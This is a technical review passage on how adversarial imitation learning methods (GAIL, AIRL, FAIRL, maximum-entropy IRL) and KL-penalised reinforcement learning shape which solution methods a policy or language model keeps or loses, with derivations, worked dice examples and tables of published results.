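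which is a true divergence and reaches zero only when the policy matches the expert. It tolerates missing methods even more than reverse KL does. For the dice problem it gives 0.24 to the committed policy and 0.58 to the spread one, a wider gap than under reverse KL. The committed policy becomes the better match once hybrids pass about 17 per cent of the other policy's traces, compared with 26 per cent under reverse KL.

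Shannon and colleagues describe each divergence by two numbers, which measure how sharply the penalty grows for outputs the policy greatly overproduces and for those it greatly underproduces. Forward KL has 1 and 2, reverse KL has 2 and 1, JS has 1 and 1, and the log D divergence has 2 and 0. Training with log D therefore penalises a policy heavily for bad traces and very little for lost methods. JS penalises both mildly, and Shannon and colleagues classify it as neither mode-seeking nor mode-covering.

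The theory was also tested by fitting one Gaussian to a mixture of two. The Gaussian was trained with the JS, log D and reverse KL rewards, using both learned and exact discriminators, and each run ended close to the minimum of the predicted divergence. This is good evidence for the derivations in one dimension, where a small discriminator can stay close to its optimum.

### AIRL's built-in policy term

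Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give AIRL's discriminator a particular form:

D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π ),

where f is a learned score and π is the policy's own probability, which the program can compute. The reward log D − log(1 − D) then simplifies to f − log π. For whole traces, the optimal D requires exp(f) = p, so f becomes the expert's log-probability and the average reward is exactly −KL(π‖p).

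Unlike the other rewards, AIRL's has a score, f = log p, that doesn't depend on the policy the discriminator trained against. The objective therefore remains correct after a large update, as long as the reward uses the policy's current probabilities. With a fixed reward, the derivations hold only for a small step, after which the discriminator is out of date. Arenz and Neumann prove a result of this kind and argue that AIRL is better understood as a non-adversarial method. They also correct the original justification by Fu and colleagues, who linked AIRL's discriminator update to maximum likelihood, which is forward KL. The two gradients coincide only once the policy has matched the expert.

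In practice, AIRL scores single state-action pairs. Fu and colleagues also tried an earlier proposal that scores entire trajectories, but it learned very poorly because its gradient estimates were so noisy. Scoring long chains of thought as wholes could well cause the same problem.

### Conflicting signs and labels

The formulas in the original papers appear to contradict one another. In Ho and Ermon's paper, D is the probability of "policy", and the policy minimises log D. If D is instead the probability of "expert", this becomes the reward −log(1 − D), so GAIL as they defined it follows JS. Their JS is twice the usual value because it leaves out the factor of one half. Fu and colleagues print the policy's reward with the opposite sign in their background section, but their algorithm uses the correct sign. Ke and colleagues print a minus sign where the JS objective needs a plus, although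 they derive it from a correct general formula.

Ghasemipour and colleagues say that GAIL minimises JS, but they write its reward as log D, where D is the discriminator's probability of "expert". Training the policy on that reward minimises 2 KL(m‖p), which is strongly mode-seeking. They also remark that GAIL's reward only discourages the policy from producing things more often than the expert does. This is true of log D, which is nearly flat wherever the expert's probability is much higher than the policy's, but not of −log(1 − D), which keeps rising there.

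### A reward for forward KL

The same reasoning works for any f-divergence. If u = p/π, the reward that gives its gradient is u f′(u) − f(u). For forward KL, this is u, or D/(1 − D), which is the reward used in Ke and colleagues' forward-KL algorithm.

Ghasemipour and colleagues rejected the reward p/π because its average over the policy's own traces is Σ π × p/π = 1 whatever the policy does, and they concluded that it gives no training signal. But the average stays at one only if the reward changes along with the policy. Reinforcement learning holds the reward fixed during a step, so the gradient of the average reward is Σ (p/π) ∇π. This is the negative of the forward KL gradient, so following it lowers forward KL.

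Their alternative, FAIRL, uses the reward −u log u, whose average over policy traces is −KL(p‖π), the right value. But holding the reward fixed gives the wrong gradient, because u contains π, which must also be differentiated to get the gradient of forward KL. Shannon and colleagues found the same confusion between value and gradient in an earlier analysis of image generators.

The table shows how each reward affects the two imperfect policies from the dice problem. The first column of numbers shows how strongly the reward pushes up the committed policy's score for addition, the method it neglects. The second shows how strongly the reward pushes down the spread policy's score for hybrids. A negative number means the reward moves the score in the wrong direction.

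| Reward | Objective | Push towards addition | Push against hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| D/(1 − D) | Forward KL | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| −log(1 − D), GAIL | 2 JS | 0.035 | 0.18 |
| log D − log(1 − D), AIRL | Reverse KL | 0.045 | 0.79 |
| log D | Reverse KL − 2 JS | 0.011 | 0.61 |
| −u log u, FAIRL | Labelled forward KL | −1.89 | −0.13 |

Developers can rescale a reward freely, so the ratio between the numbers in each row matters more than their size. Under forward KL, the push against hybrids is 0.6 times as strong as the push towards the missing method. The ratio is 5 under JS, 17 under reverse KL and 58 under log D.

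FAIRL pushes the committed policy further away from addition and the spread policy towards more hybrids. Its reward is highest when the expert writes a trace about 37 per cent as often as the policy does, and it falls as that ratio rises further. When the policy nearly matches the expert, the reward therefore favours traces that the policy already overproduces. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed this odd shape and interpreted it as covering the expert's behaviour from the outside inwards. For traces that the policy overproduces by a factor of more than about 2.7, the reward does rise with the ratio, as it should, which may be why a policy that starts far from the expert can still learn from it. But the usual label for FAIRL, which *f-IRL* repeats, is misleading about what its updates do.

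### Where real discriminators depart from the formulas

All of these results assume that the discriminator recovers the true ratio p/π, but in practice it has only a finite set of expert traces to learn from. A discriminator powerful enough to memorise them could give D = 0 to every new trace, including correct ones. Every new trace would then get a reward of zero under −log(1 − D) and minus infinity under log D. The method therefore works only if the discriminator cannot fully memorise the expert traces, and the ratio it learns depends on how it generalises.

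Arjovsky and Bottou measured the effect on image generators by freezing a generator partway through training and training a new discriminator against it from scratch. As the discriminator improved, the generator's gradient under the original JS loss shrank, in one case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 steps. Under log D, the gradient grew larger and noisier. So improving the discriminator can make training worse, even though it makes the formulas more accurate.

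The ratio of expert to policy traces in the discriminator's training data can also affect what the policy minimises. If the discriminator is trained on c expert traces for each policy trace, its odds become c × p/π. Arenz and Neumann note that this only adds a constant to the logit, so AIRL's reward for whole traces has the same effect as before. GAIL's reward becomes log(1 + c × p/π), which changes its shape. When c is very small, this is approximately c × p/π, the reward for forward KL. When c is very large, it approaches the reward for reverse KL plus a constant. Training the discriminator on far more policy traces than expert traces, without reweighting them, would therefore make GAIL more mode-covering.

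Constants in the reward also matter when the discriminator scores each token and traces vary in length. Ghasemipour and colleagues' derivation assumes either episodes of equal length or a fixed chance of ending at every step, and reasoning traces satisfy neither condition. GAIL's −log(1 − D) is never negative, so each extra token can add reward and encourage longer traces. The reward log D is never positive, so it can encourage the model to finish early. A policy might then prefer one solution method to another simply because of its length, which is unrelated to the divergence.

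### Does GAIL lose modes or blend them?

Two papers published in the same year appear to reach opposite conclusions about GAIL. Ke and colleagues say that it often blends an expert's modes, while Ghasemipour and colleagues group it with AIRL among the more mode-seeking methods.

Ke and colleagues support their claim with two small problems. The first is the earlier three-action bandit test, where JS favoured the mixture unless it contained too many bad actions. The second is a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square, which the expert avoids by going round either side. Moves sometimes don't go where intended, so none of the policies Ke and colleagues considered can reproduce the expert exactly. They computed the exact divergence for each of these policies. Minimising reverse KL gave a policy that followed one of the expert's routes, whereas minimising forward KL or JS gave one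 that they describe as interpolating between the two.

They then trained policies by gradient descent instead of listing them, with a discriminator for each divergence. The reverse KL version again settled on one mode, but the JS and forward KL versions did not. Their JS version uses −log(1 − D), so it is a fair test of GAIL as Ho and Ermon defined it, apart from the optional entropy bonus.

Ke and colleagues call JS mode-covering without qualification in their introduction, but later concede that it can be either mode-covering or mode-seeking. The later claim is better supported, because it agrees with their own bandit example and with Shannon and colleagues' classification. Ke and colleagues' experiments show that GAIL can blend modes when the policy can't represent the expert, but not that a language model, which can usually represent several methods separately, would do the same.

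Ghasemipour and colleagues' grouping is correct as a comparison with behaviour cloning, because JS favours commitment sooner than forward KL does, as in the dice example. It is also correct, for a stronger reason, about the log D reward that they attribute to GAIL. But it doesn't show that GAIL with its original reward collapses onto one mode, and they never ran GAIL to test this. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from using the same name for two different rewards.

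Some surveys use "mode collapse" for averaging the modes, which is the opposite failure to settling on one. Ke and colleagues use "mode-collapsing" for choosing a single mode, which they recommend when any one of the expert's methods would do. A statement that GAIL "suffers from mode collapse" could therefore mean that its policy always passes the obstacle on the same side, or that it drives into the obstacle.

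The common claim that GAIL collapses because it minimises JS is therefore unsupported. It is reasonable to expect collapse in versions that use log D as the reward, especially if the policy can't match the expert. For the original reward, the divergence alone doesn't determine whether the policy will collapse, and optimisation may well have more influence.

### Four control tasks with single-mode experts

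Neither group used an expert with several modes in its experiments on larger control tasks. Ke and colleagues compared the JS and reverse KL versions on six simulated robots. Performance was similar on three, and reverse KL reached a higher reward on the other three. They had generated each expert by reinforcement learning, and they describe the demonstrations as single-mode. Both algorithms got stuck during training until the researchers mixed in some of the task's true reward, so the comparison didn't test imitation alone.

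Ghasemipour and colleagues wanted to know why adversarial methods do so much better than behaviour cloning when demonstrations are scarce. One hypothesis was that adversarial methods match the states that the expert visits, and the other was that mode-seeking is better than mode-covering. They compared cloning, AIRL and FAIRL on four simulated robots, with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations and three random seeds. The average returns with four demonstrations, when each policy took its most likely action, were:

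| Task | Behaviour cloning | AIRL | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

Both adversarial methods beat cloning by wide margins, even with 32 demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues reasoned that the direction of KL could not explain the gap, because FAIRL uses forward KL, as cloning does. They concluded that the gain came from matching the states the expert visited.

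The conclusion is plausible, but FAIRL supports it less than they believed, because its updates don't follow the gradient of forward KL. FAIRL's policies also didn't look especially broad. When the robots sampled their actions instead of taking the most likely one, FAIRL lost less performance than AIRL in eleven of twelve combinations of task and dataset size. This suggests that FAIRL's action distributions were, if anything, narrower, although the two methods used very different reward scales, which affect how much randomness the training algorithm encourages.

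DAgger uses the same direction of KL as cloning but trains on the states that the learner reaches, and its results were similar to those of the adversarial methods. This is separate evidence for the explanation based on visited states. However, DAgger's expert labelled 8,000 new steps after each of 200 rounds, or 1.6 million in all, so DAgger also had far more information than cloning did.

The amount of data probably also matters. Cloning minimises the forward KL between whole trajectories, so a perfect clone would also visit the right states. Cloning's disadvantage must come from limited data or an imperfect fit. Ho and Ermon found that cloning performed satisfactorily on these four robots with enough demonstrations. A language model trained on hundreds of thousands of expert traces may therefore gain less from an adversarial reward than a robot trained on four demonstrations.

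Ghasemipour and colleagues left their hypothesis about mode-seeking open and wrote that testing it would require experts with multimodal behaviour. Each of their experts was one policy trained on one task, so the learners had no distinct alternative methods to keep or drop.

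## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and its two KL steps

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the expert is pursuing some unknown reward. It looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward. GAIL and AIRL both grew out of the maximum-entropy version, which fits the reward by minimising forward KL and the policy by minimising reverse KL. Whether the policy keeps all of the expert's methods depends on how well each step works.

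### Matching averages and assuming nothing else

Early IRL was ambiguous because a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal and so fits any expert. Later methods only required the learner to match the expert's average on a list of features, such as the miles of motorway in a taxi route, but many distributions over routes share the same averages. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose the distribution with the most entropy, which adds no preference between routes beyond what the averages require.

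For traces, let φ(y) be a list of features of trace y, such as whether it uses the addition method. We want the distribution q that maximises −Σ q(y) log q(y), given that Σ q(y) φ(y) equals the expert's average Σ p(y) φ(y) and that the probabilities sum to one. With a multiplier θ for each feature and λ for the sum, setting the derivative with respect to q(y) to zero gives

−log q(y) − 1 + θ·φ(y) + λ = 0,

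and therefore

q(y) = exp( r(y) ) / Z, with r(y) = θ·φ(y) and Z = Σ exp( r(y) ).

The multipliers are the weights of a reward function r. Traces with equal rewards get equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trace's probability by e, about 2.7.

The maximum-entropy model differs from one that chooses each step by the best reward it can lead to. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. A model that chooses turn by turn gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. In reasoning, a step-by-step model would similarly favour a solution method whose first step no other method shares.

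They tested the model on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 withheld trips, its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 77.7 per cent for the best rival. The difference in probability was larger. The withheld routes had an average log-probability of −6.85, compared with −7.91 under the turn-by-turn model, so the maximum-entropy model gave a typical route nearly three times the probability. Log-probability is a better measure of coverage, because a model can predict the most common route well and still give the others almost no probability.

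*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a later variant, based on causal entropy, as the most popular form of IRL. This variant handles environments where actions have random outcomes. Text generation has no such randomness because a chosen token is always added to the end of the text, so the simpler maximum-entropy form is enough here.

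### Fitting the reward minimises forward KL

The same reward weights also maximise the likelihood of the expert's traces. The average log-probability that q gives them is

Σ p(y) log q(y) = Σ p(y) r(y) − log Z.

The gradient of the expert data's average log-likelihood with respect to θ is the expert's average features minus the model's, which is zero exactly when the two match. Maximising this log-likelihood is the same as minimising forward KL, here KL(p‖q), as in behaviour cloning. But cloning adjusts the policy's token probabilities, whereas IRL adjusts a reward and obtains q from it.

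The reward can also be a neural network instead of a weighted list of features. The gradient is then

Σ p(y) ∇r(y) − Σ q(y) ∇r(y),

so each update raises the reward on expert traces and lowers it on traces drawn from the model. If the expert uses method B in 40 per cent of traces and q does so in 10 per cent, the push on B's reward is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 upwards. The updates stop changing B's reward once the two shares are equal.

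The second term is hard to estimate because it requires samples from q. Ziebart and colleagues could compute the averages exactly because a road network is small enough for dynamic programming, which sums over all routes without listing them. Nobody can do this for long texts, so practical methods train a policy to imitate q and sample from the policy.

### Finding the policy minimises reverse KL

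With the reward held fixed, this inner step looks for a policy that earns a high reward and keeps a high entropy. Writing H(π) for the entropy,

Σ π(y) r(y) + H(π) = log Z − KL(π‖q).

Since Z doesn't depend on the policy, maximising the left-hand side is the same as minimising reverse KL to q.

Entropy alone is a poor choice for text, because it treats every string alike. If all correct traces earn the same reward, a method with a thousand possible wordings gets ten times the probability of a method with a hundred. Developers of language models therefore usually replace the entropy term with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the frozen starting model. The objective becomes

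Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖G),

where β is the weight of the penalty, Z again makes the probabilities sum to one, and the target distribution is

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence, a reading that *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* recommends. The objective contains two reverse KLs, which are easy to confuse. The penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), helps define the target G, while KL(π‖G) measures how far the policy is from that target. A policy that perfectly minimises KL(π‖G) is identical to G and has all of its modes, so what the policy covers depends on G.

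### What can go wrong in each step

If the reward function can represent any preference and the inner step reaches its target exactly, the policy equals the fitted model. The whole procedure then amounts to minimising forward KL from the expert to the policy, so it recovers all the expert's methods in the right proportions, but either condition can fail.

In the earlier example of two-step solutions, a reward that scores the opening and the completion separately can't detect hybrids. The expert uses each method half the time, so setting every score to zero matches the expert's averages, and the maximum-entropy model then writes hybrids half the time. A better policy can't fix this because the target itself contains hybrids, but adding a third feature for whether the opening and the completion agree can. If the expert writes hybrids 1 per cent of the time, the fitted weight on this feature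 is ln 99, about 4.6.

Ho and Ermon make a similar point about apprenticeship learning, an older family of methods that restricts rewards to combinations of hand-picked features. If none of these rewards explains the expert's behaviour well, the policy trained on the best of them won't imitate the expert. A reward that depends only on the final answer has the opposite weakness to the hybrid example, because it removes wrong answers but doesn't capture which correct method the expert prefers.

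The inner step can fail even when the reward is right. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that a policy trained this way will be mode-seeking whenever the reward function is more flexible than the policy. They expect this to be common, since it is generally easier to design a function that scores behaviour than one that produces it. A policy that can learn only one method may then not learn the most common one, because the general form of *CoDMD*'s result also depends on how well the policy fits the method it learns. If the target is 60 per cent method A and 40 per cent method B, the policy should learn B only if its mismatch with B's traces is lower than its mismatch with A's by more than ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

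A large language model is often as flexible as the model that supplies its reward, so incomplete optimisation is probably the greater danger. Suppose the policy no longer generates B at all. The reward update keeps raising B's reward, because B appears among the expert traces and never among the policy's. But reinforcement learning only uses rewards for traces the policy generates, so B's higher reward has no direct effect on the policy.

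A policy that misses modes also makes the learned reward worse. Finn and colleagues analyse guided cost learning, which estimates Z by weighting each of the policy's samples by exp(r)/π. The estimate becomes very noisy if the policy rarely produces some high-reward traces, so guided cost learning mixes expert traces into the samples. This helps the reward step, but it doesn't by itself teach the policy to use the missing solution method.

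### How this leads to GAIL and AIRL

The two steps resemble the alternating training of a discriminator and a policy, and Finn and colleagues show that the two procedures can be made the same. Their discriminator has the form AIRL later adopted, G/(G + π), applied to whole traces, where G is now the learned estimate of the expert distribution. Training the policy on the discriminator's logit is then the inner step above. Training the discriminator gives the same gradient as fitting the reward by maximum likelihood with a particular sampling estimate of Z.

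That second equality also depends on the inner step. For a trace with expert probability p, the likelihood gradient raises the score by p − G, while the discriminator's gradient raises it by π(p − G)/(G + π). If the policy has reached its target, π = G and the second increase is half the first, which only changes the step size. But suppose the expert uses B 40 per cent of the time, the learned target gives it 20 per cent, and the policy uses it 1 per cent of the time. The likelihood gradient then raises the score by 0.20, and the discriminator's by less than 0.01. Such a discriminator therefore corrects the reward very slowly for a method that the policy has nearly stopped using.

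Finn and colleagues conclude that GAIL's policy, too, optimises a reward learned by maximum-entropy IRL. Their proof fits AIRL better, because it uses the logit as the reward and GAIL does not. The link between GAIL and IRL comes more directly from Ho and Ermon, who asked what policy results from running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the reward it finds. They add a penalty ψ on the reward function, which discourages rewards that fit the data too closely, and prove that the resulting policy minimises

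−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E).

Here ρ_π and ρ_E measure how often the policy and the expert produce each state-action pair, and ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ, maps their difference to a single number. With no penalty on the reward, the policy must match the expert's frequencies exactly, and the rewards act as multipliers that enforce this match, as θ did in the derivation above.

Exact matching doesn't work with a finite dataset because it forbids any state-action pair absent from the data. Ho and Ermon therefore choose ψ so that the mismatch becomes JS, which gives GAIL. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes the resulting objective as JS minus a weighted entropy. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that ψ can be chosen to produce any f-divergence, so a method's origin in maximum-entropy IRL doesn't determine whether it is mode-covering or mode-seeking. With a softened match, a positive entropy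 weight also makes the best policy slightly more spread out than the expert, unless the expert is already uniform.

### A reference policy that prefers one method

The effect of the reference policy is easiest to see through odds. For two traces, Z cancels, and GX-Chen and colleagues write the result as

log( G(y₁)/G(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β.

The same formula holds for whole methods if all traces of a method earn the same reward. Suppose the reference policy uses method A 90 per cent of the time and method B 10 per cent, while the expert uses A 60 per cent and B 40 per cent.

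If both methods earn the same reward, the last term is zero and the target is 90/10 whatever the value of β, so changing the strength of the penalty doesn't raise B's share. A checker that gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones gives correct traces from both methods the same reward. If 30 per cent of the reference policy's traces were faulty hybrids and the rest were split 90/10, then at β = 0.1 the hybrids would fall to about two in 100,000, but the correct traces would still be split 90/10.

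To match the expert's proportions, the odds of A to B must fall from 9 to 1.5, a factor of 6. B's reward must therefore exceed A's by β ln 6, or about 1.79β. When β is small, this difference is tiny and small errors in it have large effects. The table shows A's share of the target when B's reward is 0.05 too low or 0.05 too high.

| β | Extra reward B needs | A's share, B's reward too low | A's share, B's reward too high |
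|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.179 | 71.2% | 47.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.0179 | 99.6% | 1.0% |

At β = 0.01, an error of 0.05 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, so a policy that matched this target perfectly would appear to have collapsed.

Only r/β matters, and a learned reward can shrink along with β, so a small β isn't harmful in itself. In full maximum-entropy IRL, the next reward update would also correct the error. When the policy uses A 99.6 per cent of the time and the expert uses it 60 per cent of the time, the gradient pushes A's reward down and B's up. But the updates have to be small compared with β, or they will swing the policy from almost all A to almost all B and back. The danger is greater when developers freeze the reward after fitting it, because its errors then go uncorrected.

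*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same exponential target and argues that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every trace with some probability under the reference policy keeps some in the target. This guarantee holds but is very weak. In the bottom row of the table, where B's reward is too low, B still has 0.4 per cent, but a user who samples ten solutions would usually not see it.

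### Collapse written into the objective

GX-Chen and colleagues use these formulas to argue that the direction of KL matters less than the shape of the target. Reinforcement learning with a reverse KL penalty is a form of distribution matching, so if the target puts nearly all its probability on one solution, a perfectly trained policy will too. They call a target multimodal only if all high-reward samples have high probability, and show that common settings often produce targets that are not multimodal. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 between two samples multiplies the odds of the higher-reward one over the other by more than 10⁴³.

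They checked the formula by training a table of 100 probabilities on a made-up reward with two peaks. The first peak had a reward of 0.75 and the second 1.0, but the reference policy gave the second only about a seventh as much probability as the first. The formula predicts that the two peaks are equally likely at β = 0.132. In the experiment, the preference switched from the first peak to the second as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

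Replacing the penalty with forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), doesn't produce the mode-covering behaviour usually associated with forward KL. The target becomes β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep the relative probabilities they have under the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, for general rewards, this objective's gradient isn't that of a forward KL to any fixed target.

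The direction of the penalty still makes some difference. In the 90/10 example, a forward KL penalty requires B's reward to exceed A's by 1.25β. At β = 0.01, making B's reward 0.05 too high leaves A with 14 per cent of the target, compared with 1 per cent under reverse KL. Making it 0.05 too low leaves B with about 2 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent under reverse KL. The forward penalty is less sensitive to these errors because probability falls in inverse proportion to the reward gap, not exponentially. According to the ICLR 2026 version of the paper's abstract, the type of penalty helps determine the target's shape.

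Many training programs don't apply the reverse KL penalty they appear to. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning models, which adds an estimate of reverse KL directly to the loss. The estimate is correct on average, but its gradient is not, because the program doesn't differentiate through the sampling of the text. At each token, the expected gradient is instead that of forward KL from the reference policy, computed on text sampled from the policy being trained. The exponential target therefore only approximately describes models trained with GRPO. Shah and colleagues found that subtracting the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) from the reward gives the correct gradient, and that models trained this way performed better on both the training tasks and other tasks.

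### Raising the reward of rare solutions

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), follows from the odds formula. In each batch, it takes the samples whose reward passes a threshold and picks the one that the reference policy finds most likely, the anchor z. Every other good sample y then gets the reward

r(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ),

which cancels the reference policy's preference. Samples below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. If methods A and B were single traces with reward 1, then at β = 0.01 B's reward would rise to 1.022 and the target would become 50/50.

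This doesn't quite suit imitation, since the expert in the example uses the methods 60/40. MARA also equalises probability across individual traces rather than methods, so a method with more wordings still gets more of the target probability. Among correct traces, it even removes the reference policy's bias towards ordinary over clumsy prose. That may matter little in practice, because the policy only learns from traces it samples, but it could be a problem in long training runs.

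*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) instead changes the reference policy, multiplying its probabilities by a guide function that favours underexplored traces. In the exponential target, multiplying the reference probability by a factor has the same effect as adding β times the factor's logarithm to the reward. Multiplying B's reference probability by 6 would therefore give the expert's 60/40 split. The two remedies differ mainly in how they decide which traces to favour.

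GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on open-ended chat with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They compared it with GRPO and with RLOO, another standard policy-gradient method. The first column of results comes from a reward model that played no part in training:

| Model | Held-out reward | Distinct answer types | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
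| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward KL version clearly improves quality, but the evidence on variety is mixed. The standard errors on the number of answer types are about 0.25, so the reverse KL version is not clearly different from the others. No trained model regained the semantic diversity of the starting model. In a drug-design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the usual algorithm (6,834 against 6,569 in one setting), but they didn't cover a wider range of structures.

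In the test most relevant to problems with several valid answers, Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, and both answers earned a reward of 1. With ordinary training across a range of β values, all but one of the runs produced a model that gave only one answer. With MARA, many runs produced models that gave the two answers almost equally often.

This is good evidence for the remedy, but it fits the explanation less well than it seems to. With equal rewards, the target keeps the starting model's odds between answers 1 and 2, so a run that gives only one answer has moved away from its target unless the starting model almost never gave the other. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, but apparently not all did, and the target never makes the less likely of two equally rewarded answers the more likely one. The target explains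 why ordinary training doesn't make a rare method more common relative to an equally rewarded one, but the complete loss of an answer must come at least partly from the optimisation.

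## How policy optimisation concentrates on one solution

In GX-Chen and colleagues' random-number test, models gave only one of two equally rewarded answers, although the target would normally have included both. Training can lose a solution in this way because the reward is out of date, because the policy's batches no longer contain the solution, or because another solution gains a small lead that reinforces itself.

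### When the discriminator falls behind

AIRL's logit reward, log p − log π, discourages any method the policy overuses, as long as log π is up to date. AIRL can recompute log π at every update, but an ordinary discriminator stores the old policy's probabilities in its weights and needs further training to change them.

Suppose an ordinary discriminator has learned the exact ratio for the committed policy in the dice problem, π₀, and developers then freeze it. Its reward, log(p/π₀), is −0.67 for subtraction, 3.89 for addition and 0 for the hybrid. Let the policy chase this reward by multiplying each trace's probability by exp(ηr) and rescaling, where η measures how far it has moved. This gives the exponential target from maximum-entropy IRL, with π₀ as the reference policy and β = 1/η:

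π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1−η) · p(y)^η.

| η | Subtraction | Addition | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 89.7% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | 9.4% | 90.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 98.9% | 0.04% |

At η = 1 the policy matches the expert exactly, but the frozen reward still favours addition, and by η = 2 the policy has collapsed onto that method. A discriminator retrained at that point would give subtraction a reward of 3.86 and push the policy back towards it. Without retraining, the policy ends up using only addition. If the frozen reward were instead log p, with no correction for the policy, the policy would end up using only subtraction, because the expert uses subtraction 50 per cent of the time and addition 49 per cent.

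GRPO probably makes overshooting more likely. It samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. As the policy approaches the expert, the gaps between rewards shrink, which would normally make the policy change more slowly, but the division enlarges the gaps again. In a group with four subtraction answers and four addition answers, the scaled rewards are +1 and −1 whether the original gap was 4 or 0.08. When the policy nearly matches the expert, a small discriminator error can therefore push it as hard as a large real difference did earlier.

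### The argument over image generators

The same problem, called mode collapse, occurs in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator produces images and a discriminator compares them with real ones. Many researchers blamed it on the JS divergence, but Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, argued that the training procedure was at fault. GANs trained to minimise forward KL also produced only a few modes. GANs often produced fewer modes than they could represent, whereas even reverse KL favours as many modes as the model can represent.

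Goodfellow's explanation is based on the order in which the generator and discriminator adapt. In theory, the generator should minimise its loss against a discriminator that has already adapted to it. If the order is reversed, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator, and its best response is to produce only the highest-scoring output. Updating both at once doesn't clearly favour either order, but Goodfellow observed that it often behaves like the reversed one. The frozen discriminator in the dice example is an extreme case of the reversed order.

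The tutorial illustrates this with a GAN trained on a ring of separate clusters. The generator produces one cluster at a time and moves on when the discriminator learns to reject it. A simpler game, in which one player changes x to lower the product xy and the other changes y to raise it, shows why such cycles can persist. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, but if both players take very small steps simultaneously, they circle it at a constant distance. With larger steps, they spiral outwards.

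Unrolled GANs provide good evidence that GANs lose modes because of how they are trained. The method keeps the same underlying game but changes the training procedure, so that each generator update accounts for how the discriminator will respond over its next few updates. Looking ahead ten or fewer steps noticeably reduced the loss of modes, and on a toy mixture the generator covered every cluster.

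Later analysis by Shannon and colleagues implies that the log D reward, which GANs commonly use in practice, penalises missing modes even less than reverse KL does. A GAN trained with this reward therefore has little pressure to recover a lost mode, whatever caused it to be lost. This makes the divergence harder to dismiss as a factor, but it doesn't refute Goodfellow's second argument, because the divergence corresponding to log D is also lowest when the generator covers every mode.

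Collapse can also happen without a moving discriminator. In *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) studied models that fit a fixed target by minimising KL. They analysed gradient descent on mixtures of Gaussians, in the limit of very small steps, and found collapse even when the model could represent every mode and conditions were statistically favourable. They trace it to two mechanisms, in which the components' means align and components' weights vanish. The second resembles the reverse KL gradient described earlier, which weakens as the policy uses a method less.

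The evidence therefore supports Goodfellow on the main point, that training can lose modes that minimising the divergence would preserve. But the choice of divergence still affects how strongly training pushes probability back towards a neglected mode.

### Keeping old negatives

Continuing to show a discriminator older samples can keep it from reacting too strongly to the latest policy. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) applied this to language models in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, starting from generative adversarial distillation (GAD). GAD trains a discriminator to score a teacher's response above the student's response to the same prompt, and the student learns from these scores through GRPO. The discriminator's negatives, the examples it learns to score lower, come only from the current student.

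Ma and colleagues prove that the best possible score for a response y is

r(y) = log( p(y)/q(y) ) + c,

where p is the teacher's distribution, q is the distribution of negatives, and c is the same for every response to a prompt. For any two responses, the loss is lowest when the difference between their scores equals the difference between their values of log(p/q). This formula satisfies that condition for every pair at once. Changing the negatives therefore changes the reward itself.

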